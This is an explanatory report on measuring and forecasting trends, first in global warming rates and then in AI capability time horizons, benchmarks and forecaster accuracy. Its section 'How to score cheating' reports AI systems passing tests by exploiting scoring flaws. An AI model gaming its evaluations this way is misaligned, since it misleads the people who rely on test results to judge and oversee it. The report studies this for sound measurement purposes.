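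| Foster and Rahmstorf, line with one bend | From 2013–14 to 2024 | 0.34–0.42 °C |
| Forster and colleagues, warming caused by humans | 2016–2025 | 0.27 °C (range 0.2–0.4) |
| Climate models, average reported by Lenssen | 2000–2012 | 0.18 °C |
| Climate models, average reported by Lenssen | 2013–2025 | 0.30 °C |

Foster and Rahmstorf rejected a straight line with both of their methods, but the methods gave incompatible rates for the last decade. The evidence that the rate has changed is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular current rate. They consider the smooth curve a poor guide to the present rate because straight lines through successive ten-year windows agree much better with the line that has one bend. For general use, the figure from Forster and colleagues is safer because it comes with a wide range and follows a method that the IPCC has assessed.

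The disagreement is narrower than the headlines suggest. In a reply to Lenssen under the commentary, Foster wrote that estimates of 0.24, 0.27 and 0.30 °C per decade all had supporters, but that nobody he knew still believed the rate was slightly below 0.2. Climate models also show some acceleration, although Lenssen points out that individual simulations vary so much that it is hard to detect in any one of them.

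The cause matters most for forecasts, but Foster and Rahmstorf did not investigate it. The leading explanation is that countries have cleaned up air pollution, whose particles reflect sunlight and had been masking part of the warming. A one-off loss of that cooling would speed up warming for a while but would not make it keep accelerating. Forster and colleagues attribute the high rate to both this effect and record greenhouse gas emissions.

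### Putting the rate into words

Scientists increasingly state the rate of change before the current level. IGCC (2026), the policymakers' brief that accompanies the work of Forster and colleagues, opens by stating that the planet is accumulating heat at an accelerating rate, before giving the level of human-caused warming, 1.37 °C in 2025. The University of Leeds press release also leads with the rate in its title, *Major climate report shows Earth is getting hotter faster*.

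Acceleration is hard to convey because it is a change in a rate. The brief's main example is the Earth's energy imbalance, the difference between the energy the planet takes in and the energy it releases. The imbalance is a flow, and it has more than doubled since 1976–1995, so heat is building up more than twice as fast. A reader could easily take this to mean that the temperature or the speed of warming has doubled. This is the bathtub mistake again, and a writer can prevent it by stating the warming rate separately.

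A rate per decade also has the weakness that 0.27 °C sounds trivial to people who see the temperature change by ten degrees in a day. Comparing it with past warming gives a sense of scale. As the last ice age ended, the world warmed by roughly 6 °C over about 8,000 years, or less than 0.1 °C per century. The current rate equals 2.7 °C per century, more than thirty times as fast. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because an average over thousands of years hides periods of faster warming, while the modern figure covers a single decade.

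A date is easier to grasp than a rate. The Potsdam Institute press release *Significant acceleration of global warming since 2015* quotes Stefan Rahmstorf as saying that if the rate of the past ten years continues, the world will pass the Paris Agreement's 1.5 °C limit before 2030. Dates also show what the dispute over the rate means in practice. Starting from 1.37 °C in 2025, warming would reach 2 °C in about 2057 at 0.20 °C per decade, about 2048 at 0.27, and about 2043 at 0.36.

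People tend to overlook the condition attached to such a date. Lenssen described the crossing of 1.5 °C by 2030 as a forecast, and Foster corrected him, saying that he and Rahmstorf had described only what would happen if the pace of the last decade continued. Foster added that the press should have emphasised the faster warming instead of the date. Publishing two or three dates for different rates would make the condition harder to overlook.

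Nobody seems to have tested these wordings by giving some people the rate of warming and others only the level. The research on yes-or-no graphs varied how the data looked, not whether people were given the rate, and Lewandowsky asked people to find the trend themselves. The closest evidence on giving dates comes from the Swiss epidemic experiment, in which students estimated the time to a threshold far better than the number of cases. Part of that advantage arose because compounding magnifies errors in the number of cases. Steady warming doesn't compound, so dates may help less here.

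In a simple experiment, one group could read that human-caused warming had reached 1.37 °C in 2025. A second could also read that it was rising by 0.27 °C per decade, and a third could read the level and the year in which warming would pass 1.5 °C at that pace. All three would then estimate the warming in 2050 if the pace stayed the same. The answer is about 2.05 °C, so researchers could measure both how well people understood the trend and how worried they were.

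## How steep are the measured AI trends, and how far can they be extended?

The length of task that AI systems can complete, called their time horizon, has been multiplying, whereas steady warming adds a similar amount each decade. METR's latest estimate, from November 2026, is that the time horizon of the most capable systems doubles about every 3.6 months, or tenfold a year. Other estimates run from under fourfold to seventeenfold a year, depending on which years and tasks researchers include. Horizons have clearly grown fast on work that a computer can check. Evidence about messier work is thinner, and there is no trend line for the practical help that AI gives novices in biology.

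### How METR measures a time horizon

For the version of the test that it used until November, METR collected about 230 tasks, mostly in software and research, that take people anywhere from one second to more than twenty hours. Skilled people did some of the tasks against the clock, and researchers estimated how long the others would take. Each AI system attempts each task about eight times, and every attempt counts as a pass or a fail. A system may fail a ten-minute task and pass an eight-hour one, so METR fits a smooth curve through the results. In an analysis of the method published in March, METR (2026) set out the formula. If a task takes a person t hours, the system's chance of success is

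1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where h is the 50% time horizon and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives one half. The 80% horizon, the task length at which the system succeeds four times in five, is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

The measured level depends greatly on the chosen success rate. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives METR's first figures for that model, which Anthropic released in late 2025. Its horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%. These figures imply a β of about 0.6, so the model should pass about 70% of one-hour tasks and a little under 30% of 24-hour tasks. A headline that AI can do five-hour tasks omits that the model fails about half of them.

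Horizons also differ between kinds of work. In a note on the limits of the method, METR (2026) put the horizon for mathematics close to the one for software, but the horizon for operating a computer by looking at the screen was 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models process images poorly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

### Competing doubling times

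When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, it published doubling times for three periods that all end in late 2025. The table adds two other estimates and shows how a one-hour horizon would grow under each.

| Doubling time | What it describes | Growth in a year | One hour becomes, after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | METR's January data, from 2024 | 17-fold | 17 hours | 294 hours |
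| 3.6 months | METR's November 2026 update | 10-fold | 10 hours | 102 hours |
| 4 months | METR's 2025 estimate of the pace in 2024 | 8-fold | 8 hours | 64 hours |
| 131 days | METR's January data, from 2023 | 7-fold | 7 hours | 48 hours |
| 196 days | METR's January data, from 2019 | 3.6-fold | 3.6 hours | 13 hours |

METR usually rounds the longest doubling time to seven months. A doubling time of 207 days also rounds to seven months and would turn one hour into 3.4 hours in a year.

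Most of the disagreement comes from the starting date. Growth sped up after 2023, so a line fitted to the recent models is steeper than one fitted to all of them, but it is based on fewer models. METR's 95% interval for the doubling time since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, or about fivefold to elevenfold growth a year. METR gave no interval for the 89-day figure.

The choice of tasks also affects the measured trend. With its old task set, METR had estimated a doubling time of 109 days since 2024. After it added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised others, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. These changes made the trend line through the same models steeper.

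Two models come close to the example in the table. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of 60 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6, released a year later, had a horizon of about 12 hours. That twelvefold growth falls between the first two rows. However, Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. A horizon of 5 hours would mean growth slower than the 131-day rate, and 66 hours would mean growth far faster than any rate in the table. The comparison is evidence against the slowest rate, but it doesn't show which of the others is right.

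On 20 November, METR replaced its test with a version that includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the results and, in its full title, describes these capabilities as getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, but the human times are mostly estimates.

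Differences in the doubling time can move forecasts by more than a year. Going from a working week of 40 hours to a working year of 2,000 takes 5.6 doublings. That is 17 months if the doubling time is 89 days, 20 months if it is 3.6 months, and three years if it is 196 days.

### Hours, points, percentages and dollars

How steep a trend looks depends on the unit. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI capability has no good vertical axis, because nobody has a scale on which each step means the same amount of improvement, as each degree does on a thermometer. Tests can show that one model is better than another, but a small rise in score may reflect a large gain in capability, or the reverse. If Lewis is right, claims that AI is improving exponentially or has hit a wall reflect the choice of scale as much as the technology.

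Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one score called the Capabilities Index. The best model's score has risen by about 15 points a year since 2024. That growth is linear, so a reader who extends it in a straight line will forecast the index correctly if the trend continues. Exponential growth bias doesn't distort this forecast because it applies only to quantities that compound.

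The same progress compounds when measured in hours. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. Fifteen points a year would then mean three doublings, or eightfold growth. A reader who sees the index rise from 150 to 165 may conclude that AI got 10% better that year, and would then underestimate the change in task length as badly as someone who assumed it grew linearly.

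Percentage scores stop at 100, so they rise steeply only in the middle of their range. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains why this made long trends hard to draw before METR's chart. Models mastered each test soon after it appeared, researchers wrote a harder one, and the scores on the two were not comparable. METR avoided this problem by placing easy and hard tests on one scale, the time people need to complete them.

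METR has since tried a measure in money, the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which AI agents and human workers give equal value. Below that budget, agents are cheaper for the same result, and above it, people are. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the first test, in which six models tried to speed up the training of a small language model that volunteers had already made very fast. The estimates ranged from $0 to $3,300. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while the newer GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 achieved speed-ups of about 1% and 1.5%. A series that starts at zero has no doubling time, because doubling zero gives zero.

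### Cyber security and biology

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, measures time horizons for cyber security tasks such as finding and exploiting software flaws. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 estimated that these horizons were doubling roughly every eight months. Early in 2026 the institute shortened the estimate to under five months, and by May the newest models were ahead of that trend too. The revision raised the implied growth from less than threefold a year to more than fivefold. Someone who planned a year ahead using the earlier figure would have prepared for systems with about half the time horizon that the later one implies.

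In biology, researchers have test results from several dates, but they are percentages or comparisons with experts. The Virology Capabilities Test asks practical questions about what has gone wrong in laboratory work with viruses. When it was published in April 2025, expert virologists averaged about 22% on questions in their own specialities, and OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44%. AI companies have since run the test on newer models, but a percentage score cannot keep doubling. The Institute's trends report instead compares models with people with doctorates in biology or chemistry, and by late 2025 the best models were well ahead of them on its questions. That lead can keep growing, but it measures only how well models answer questions, and a novice may gain much less from those answers in the laboratory.

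None of these series measures uplift. To measure a trend in uplift, researchers would have to give the same laboratory task to comparable people repeatedly as new models came out, and no team appears to have done this. The main trial of novices therefore gives a level for one date. The rising test scores are at best a proxy trend, meaning a trend in something easy to measure that stands in for something harder to measure.

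Repeating a trial can be difficult, as it was for METR in software. In its first randomised trial, AI models from early 2025 slowed experienced programmers down. In a follow-up, newer models appeared to speed them up, but METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls the design unreliable now. Some programmers declined to take part or held back jobs they expected AI to speed up, so the raw data probably understate the gain. Others now run several AI agents at once, which makes the time spent on any one job hard to interpret. Biologists who repeated a trial might also find participants reluctant to work without AI.

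### Why the trends might continue

Naam, who is sceptical of extending the trend in time horizons, notes that the 80% horizon rose from a few seconds in early 2020 to four hours with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. That is about twelve doublings, and developers changed their methods several times along the way. A forecast that the next doubling would not happen would have been wrong nearly every time. This record can't show when growth will stop, though, because an epidemic also keeps doubling until it runs out of people to infect.

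Unlike percentage scores, horizons have no built-in ceiling, and AI may also be speeding up its own development. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) summarises a report by four METR researchers who spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, until the end of October 2026, studying data that outsiders cannot see. Since October 2025, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast as in the previous year and a half (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed about 80% of the extra speed to the use of AI in research, though it called this share very uncertain. It saw no sign that algorithms, computing power or data would hold back progress in the next twelve months, but had little confidence in this finding because it had changed its mind about such limits several times during the visit.

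By Naam's rule of thumb, if the index rises 1.9 times as fast, the horizon doubles in about half the time. But the index consists of tasks that are easy to check, and METR warned that it may exaggerate the real improvement and that growth in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. An Anthropic co-founder said the evidence was proprietary and could have helped competitors, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

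The cause of the acceleration is also disputed. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. METR, however, is confident that the computing power used for training did not start growing faster. Both could be right if the extra money went on staff and experiments. The cause matters for forecasts because a company can keep raising its spending only while investors pay for it, whereas AI's help with research should grow as the models improve.

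If AI speeds up its own development, each doubling will take less time than the last, and forecasts that assume a constant doubling time will be too low. Suppose the current doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The horizon would then grow from a working week to a working year in 16 months instead of 20. The same formula gives an infinite horizon after 36 months, because the shrinking doubling times add up to a finite total, so it is unsuitable for forecasts that far ahead. If each doubling instead took 10% longer than the last, reaching a working year would take 26 months.

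### Too few long tasks

To measure a model's horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it can't. The best models have now passed most of the hard ones. In January, METR had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and it had timed people on five. METR warned on its chart that figures above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR's analysis in March shows how sensitive the longest horizon estimates had become to small changes in method. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 fell from almost 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes when METR left out the publicly available tasks. It fell to 9 hours when METR instead counted the model as having passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, even though that would be a better performance. The model's few failures on easy tasks had flattened the fitted curve, and a flatter curve stays above a 50% success rate up to longer task lengths.

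Errors in the human times probably bias the results in the same direction. METR found that 80% of its researchers' estimates were within a factor of four of the true length. With errors of that size, the longest estimates are likely to be too high, so a model that passes those tasks gets too much credit.

These problems make the trend look somewhat steeper than it is, because they affect the newest models most. Growth in the horizon from one hour to 12 in a year is a doubling every 3.4 months. If the true figure for Opus 4.6 was 7 hours 11 minutes, the horizon grew about sevenfold in the year, doubling every 4.2 months.

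Longer tasks are expensive to build. Timing two people on each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of skilled work, which is probably why the November version relies mostly on estimates.

### How to score cheating

AI systems sometimes pass a test by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. METR normally counts this as a failure. In June 2026, METR (2026) scored the same attempts by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in three ways and showed that the result depended on how it counted these passes.

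| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

Less than five months earlier, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached a time horizon of about 12 hours. Depending on the row, the horizon had stalled, was doubling in under two months, or was doubling about once a month. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust.

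There is a reasonable case for each treatment. A system that cheats has not shown that it can do the work, which supports counting the attempt as a failure. But it might have done the work if the shortcut had not existed, so counting failures this way may give too low a figure. Leaving the attempts out avoids both assumptions, but it discards the data on several of the longest tasks and makes the interval too wide to use.

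### Work inside the companies

Critics have long objected that METR's tasks are unlike real jobs. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the group of people METR timed was small and unrepresentative, and quotes METR's own list of ways its tasks differ from real ones. A computer has to be able to score every task, which rules out most tasks that depend on judgment. No task involves working with other agents, and few penalize mistakes or limit the resources a system can use.

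OpenAI and Google have published success rates on tasks that their own staff gave to AI agents. Naam calculates from these that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting in the agents' favour for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Estimates based on the Epoch index and METR's chart are 41 and 33 times as high.

Part of that gap comes from how METR defines task length. It uses the time a generally skilled programmer would need, and a specialist who knows the project may be up to ten times faster. Even the full factor of ten would leave a gap of three or four times. Naam's more serious claim is that the real horizon is growing more slowly than the measured one, so the gap is widening.

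OpenAI's figures support him at one success rate but not at another. In *Research acceleration*, OpenAI estimates success rates for longer tasks as well as for the two-to-four-hour ones. Fitting METR's formula to both groups, with each placed at the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale, gives the horizons in the last two rows.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
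| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% | |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% | |
| Calculated 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | About 5 months |
| Calculated 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | About 19 months |

The agents became much more likely to finish long jobs but hardly more reliable on short ones. For someone who wants to know whether an agent will sometimes produce a good result, the relevant row is 50%, where growth is only a little slower than on METR's test. For a manager who wants to stop checking the agent's work, the relevant row is 80% or a stricter one, and the 80% row shows little change. The calculation is rough because the 80% horizons fall well below the range of the tasks, and because researchers may have given the agents harder jobs as their trust grew, which would hide some of the improvement.

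Averages also hide differences between tasks. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring a training run, but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that deliver its models to users.

METR's November update included a few tasks that call for judgment. In one, AI models designed new AI tests for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. There are signs of progress on the design task. Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas it had rated every model from a year earlier clearly below. There are too few of these tasks to estimate a growth rate.

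### Limits and plateaus

Many quantities that grow exponentially at first later level off in an S-shaped curve. In the standard version, the growth rate equals the original rate multiplied by the share of the ceiling still left. A quantity at 10% of its ceiling is growing at 90% of its original rate, so a doubling time that began at 3.6 months has risen only to 4.0 months. METR's interval for growth since 2023 is much wider than that difference. The data are therefore consistent both with growth that continues for many years and with growth that levels off at ten times the present horizon, or about ten working weeks.

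Limits on computing power are most likely to slow these trends, because chips, electricity and money restrict how long developers can keep multiplying the amount they use in training. Slower growth in computing power would slow the growth of the horizon without stopping it at once. If the error rate falls as a power of computing power, and computing power doubles half as often, the horizon also doubles half as often. A doubling time of 3.6 months would become 7.2 months, and the horizon would still triple every year.

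An online post from early 2026, *METR Time Horizons*, put growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and predicted a return to the slower pace in 2026 or 2027. It based this prediction on the limits to expanding reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from automatic scoring. While this training used a small part of the computing budget, developers could expand it very quickly by moving resources into it. Once it uses a large part, it can grow only as fast as the whole budget. METR's November estimate of a 3.6-month doubling time is still tenfold growth a year, so the slowdown had not appeared by then, but it could still come in 2027.

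Other forecasts of AI progress have already proved too slow. The Think Fast tests measure how well models do without first writing out their reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, the tests' developers made a median prediction that time horizons on such tasks could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Their paper *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra's horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes, and Astra came close to exhausting the tests.

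Scores on individual tests repeatedly level off, and this is the plateau people see most often. It happens because the models can already answer all the questions on the test, so it doesn't show whether the models have stopped improving.

Sceptics have been right about some dates. In spring 2025, Marcus's *The latest AI scaling graph* dismissed an online prediction that within twelve months AI would do a reasonable job on most of the messiest intellectual tasks longer than an hour. The prediction failed on the nearest available measure. In March 2026, eleven months after the chart update that prompted such predictions, OpenAI's agents were still failing most of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks, though by October they were completing nearly half.

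## Do people underestimate AI progress for the same reason?

Many people underestimate what AI will achieve. Exponential growth bias probably accounts for part of the error, but no experiment has shown how much. The closest studies found that people had outdated information about AI and were reluctant to accept unwelcome conclusions about it. Expert forecasters have guessed too low on many AI questions and too high on a few, and most of their mistakes do not seem to come from underestimating compound growth.

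### What people expect of AI

The most direct evidence comes from *Unaware or Unaccepting* (Meikle, 2018), a doctoral dissertation in business administration that reports six studies of Americans recruited on Mechanical Turk. In September 2017, Meikle asked 213 people in what year computers or robots would be able to do each of twelve things, or had already done them. By his account, computers had already done four of them between 2015 and 2017, when they beat a person at matching images, identified types of cancer, beat professional poker players and checked legal documents for errors. The median answer was 2030 for identifying types of cancer and 2020 for the other three. Depending on the task, 5–15% said computers would never manage it.

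These people had an outdated idea of the level of AI, but they may not have misjudged its growth. Someone who had not heard about the poker match would give a late date even if they understood compounding well. "Identify types of cancer" is also vague, since it could mean one successful trial or routine use in hospitals.

Meikle predicted that people would underestimate future AI progress, but he did not find this when he asked 388 people two questions from earlier surveys of AI specialists. The median member of the public gave even odds that a machine would do most human professions as well as a typical person by 2040, while the specialists had said 2045. For a computer that could pass as human in an hour of typed conversation, the public said 2030 and the specialists 2040. However, the specialists had answered between 2009 and 2013, so they knew less about recent progress.

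A third study tested exponential growth bias itself by asking 455 people to guess the future balance of a one-dollar bank deposit. At 10% interest, 61% guessed too low for the balance after twenty years, and at rates of 50% or more, over 90% did. The median error at 10% was $3.73, exactly the gap between the correct balance of $6.73 and the $3.00 that simple interest would give. Meikle concluded that the same bias makes people underestimate AI. But he did not ask the same people about both, so he could not check whether those who did worst with the deposit also gave the latest dates for AI.

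Meikle and Bonner made this argument in a psychology journal in 2024, in *Unaware and Unaccepting*. According to the University of Kansas news item *People underestimate AI capabilities due to 'exponential growth bias,' study finds*, the article reports two experiments with several hundred Americans and attributes low estimates of what AI can do to the bias. The item also contains a figure that is wrong by a factor of a million. Meikle asks whether people would rather have a billion dollars or a penny doubled 64 times, and the item gives the second as "more than 184 billion dollars", when it is about 184 quadrillion. Someone probably wrote the wrong word, but few readers would notice the error, even though it leaves out about twenty doublings.

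### Unwelcome conclusions

Meikle and Bonner's other finding is that people reject unwelcome implications of rapid progress even when they chose the growth rate themselves. To test this in an experiment in the dissertation, Meikle asked 802 people how many times more intelligent computers are than humans, or the reverse, and how fast computers improve each year. Half the participants compared computers with chimpanzees instead of humans. He then showed them what their answers implied. For example, someone who thought humans were a thousand times more intelligent than computers, and that computers improve by 50% a year, learned that computers would be about 600,000 times more intelligent than humans in fifty years.

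People agreed less that computers would outstrip humans (4.29 on average on a seven-point scale) than that computers would outstrip chimpanzees (4.54). The difference is small, about 0.16 standard deviations, though it was 0.36 among the 318 people who had chosen growth of 50% a year or more. Meikle attributes the gap to motivated reasoning, the tendency to reach the conclusions one would prefer. Another possible explanation is that people find it easier to believe that computers will outdo chimpanzees. "Reject" is too strong a word for these answers, because the average was above the midpoint of the scale even for the conclusion about humans.

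Two further experiments varied how pleasant the future sounded. In one, 639 people rated their agreement with forecasts such as the claim that by 2060 computers will be capable of most tasks that humans can do today. Average agreement was 4.16 for the plain forecasts, 4.15 when they came with good consequences, and 3.66 when they came with bad consequences such as mass unemployment. The gap between the plain forecasts and those with bad consequences was 0.39 standard deviations. Wishful thinking could explain this gap, but so could people believing the forecast and doubting the unemployment. The gap between good and bad consequences is better evidence for motivated reasoning, because both versions added claims that a person might doubt.

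The last experiment, with 909 people, tested whether the two biases reinforce each other. Participants read that computers would either replace people in jobs or help them, starting with 50,000 of America's 125 million jobs, and that the number would grow by 50,000, 10% or 50% a year. They agreed less with the unwelcome version (3.48 against 4.09), and slightly less when growth was fastest. But the unwelcome version did not make them discount fast growth significantly more than slow growth (p = 0.28). The effect of speed is also hard to interpret, because the statement gave the year by which computers would affect essentially every job as 4516 for the slowest growth and 2055 for the fastest, and anyone might find the nearer date less believable. The 2055 date also doesn't match the study's own numbers, since growth of 50% a year would reach every job in about 2038.

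Motivated reasoning about AI also appears outside these samples. *Motivated reasoning about artificial intelligence in public policy* reports two preregistered studies in Germany in which people's attitudes to AI distorted their reasoning in all three policy areas tested. The studies covered AI in public services, not the speed of AI progress. People who admire AI, or work for a company that sells it, may also be motivated to overestimate how fast it is improving.

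### Forecasters have erred in both directions

Serious forecasters should be less prone to wishful thinking. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute gathered 169 subject experts and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier contests, for a forecasting tournament. Its report *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scores their forecasts on the 38 questions whose answers are now known. These include three on AI's test scores in mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and one on when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. On average, the experts gave the actual results on these four questions a probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%. The superforecasters gave the actual timing of the Olympiad win a probability of 2.3%.

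The same people overestimated progress in climate technology. Machines removed 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024. The median superforecaster had predicted 32 times that amount, and the median expert 60 times. Here the forecasters seem to have expected rapid growth that did not happen.

Forecasts of AI progress were again too low in later surveys by the Forecasting Research Institute. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that in late 2025 the median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. This result is less surprising than the score suggests, because the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, and earlier models had together solved three, though no single model had solved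 more than one.

A different group did better on a survey about 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses the answers of 421 people. The AI Digest organised the survey and recruited them mainly through X and its monthly newsletter. Half of the respondents expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

| Question about the end of 2025 | Figure in the survey | Median forecast | Result |
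|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning problems (RE-Bench, human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Simple computer tasks (OSWorld) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cyber security contests (Cybench) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Software repairs (SWE-bench Verified) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
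| Americans who call computers or technology the country's biggest problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

Some of the errors had nothing to do with growth. Many people guessed low on cybersecurity because they thought companies would avoid publishing high scores that might alarm the public.

People can also project too much growth. The scenario *AI 2027*, published in 2025, describes companies using AI to automate AI research, leading to a surge in capabilities. Its authors have since judged that real progress was slower than in the scenario. But in August 2026, their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* moved their forecasts slightly earlier.

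### Do the low forecasts come from linearisation?

Test scores cannot show whether exponential growth bias makes people underestimate AI progress. A percentage cannot keep compounding, so a forecaster who guesses 62% when the answer is 82% did not go wrong by ignoring compounding. Revenue and time horizons are better evidence because they compound.

The revenue forecasts were low for a different reason. Epoch AI found that many respondents had assumed revenue would double or triple in the year, so they were already treating growth as multiplication. Revenue actually grew about 4.8-fold, from a true starting figure of $6.4 billion that was higher than the one in the survey. Even tripling the correct starting figure would have given only $19.2 billion. Teaching the forecasters about compound interest would not have corrected the growth rate they assumed, which was too low.

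The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) allows a rough test for time horizons because it gives two forecasts from each group. In April and May 2026, people predicted the longest 80% horizon that any AI system would reach by the end of the year, starting from 1.5 hours, and the year in which it would reach 8 hours. The third column below extends each group's forecast for 2026 at a constant doubling time, and the fourth extends it by adding the same number of hours each month.

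| Group | Median forecast for end of 2026 | 8 hours if doubling continues | 8 hours if growth is linear | Median forecast for 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2027 | 2028 | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2027 | 2028 | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2027 | 2029 | 2037 |

The superforecasters' date fits linearisation. The experts and the public expected an 8-hour horizon later than even a straight line would predict, so neglecting compounding cannot fully explain their forecasts. They may have expected growth to slow, or taken little account of their own first answer. The medians come from separate questions and may not come from the same person. Some forecasters may also have allowed for METR running out of tasks long enough to measure an 8-hour horizon.

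The forecasts for 2026 soon looked low. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes, already above the public's forecast for December.

### What would tell the explanations apart

Researchers could test for exponential growth bias by telling people that a time horizon is 3 hours and doubles every four months, then asking what it would be in two years if that continued. The correct answer is 192 hours. Researchers could then ask what people actually expect. An error in the first answer would indicate the bias, and a lower second answer would indicate doubt about the trend. If the bias matters, people told that the horizon doubles every four months should also forecast longer horizons than people told the same rate as 19% growth a month, because Schonger and Sele's students made far better estimates from doubling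 times.

Researchers could test for motivated reasoning by showing people the same numbers under different labels, as Lewandowsky did when he presented temperatures as share prices. If people extended a curve less far when it described AI than when it described batteries, their arithmetic could not explain the difference. They might dislike the outcome, or they might know something about AI that makes them doubt the curve. To separate these explanations, a second version would have to make the AI outcome welcome. The 2025 survey is a small piece of evidence against wishful thinking among the well informed. Three-quarters of its forecasters saw a greater than 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to something as bad as human extinction, so they were not avoiding unpleasant thoughts, yet they underestimated revenue by almost half.

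Distrust of benchmarks would affect forecasts differently. People who distrust benchmarks may expect high scores and little practical effect, but their distrust gives them no reason to forecast low scores. Epoch AI cites Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize who has argued that human-level AI is decades away, as an example of someone who may expect rapid progress on benchmarks but doubts how much it means. So researchers should ask forecasters separately about benchmark scores and real work.

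People who have a reason to expect AI progress to slow should be able to name the limit, say when it will bind, and change their forecast if that date passes without a slowdown. Simple trend damping might produce the same low forecast without a reason. The Forecasting Research Institute collects written reasons with its forecasts. Some of its panellists attributed high company valuations and the rush to build data centres to a bubble, which would be a reason to expect slower progress when the money runs out. Others expected AI agents to raise companies' revenue dramatically without more staff.

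No experiment seems to have tested whether people expect more of AI when its progress is described as a doubling time rather than as a monthly percentage or a current score. The closest studies tested other things. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports an online experiment on how people interpret accounts of AI as a help or a burden to the environment. A University of Zurich study of over 10,000 British and American participants found that people who read warnings of catastrophe still worried more about present harms such as bias and job losses (SciTechDaily, *Today's AI Risks Are Scarier Than Doomsday Predictions, Study Finds*, 2025).

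### The comparison with early 2020

Without such an experiment, people often argue by analogy. In a 2025 blog post, *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again*, the AI researcher Julian Schrittwieser compared commentary on AI with the first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic, when commentators treated the virus as a remote problem even though the growth in cases already pointed to a global outbreak. He argued that people now see AI make mistakes and conclude that it will never do the work well.

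People mistakenly judge the future of both AI and the coronavirus from present levels when a series of dated measurements is available. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* shows that Americans misjudged the growth of the virus. Waiting does similar harm in both cases, because governments and companies need time to prepare.

But an epidemic's early growth continues by default, whereas the growth of time horizons depends on developers continuing to find money, chips and better methods. Confirmed cases were also a direct, though incomplete, count of what people feared. A time horizon is a proxy for AI's effects on jobs, science or security, and those effects may grow at a different rate.

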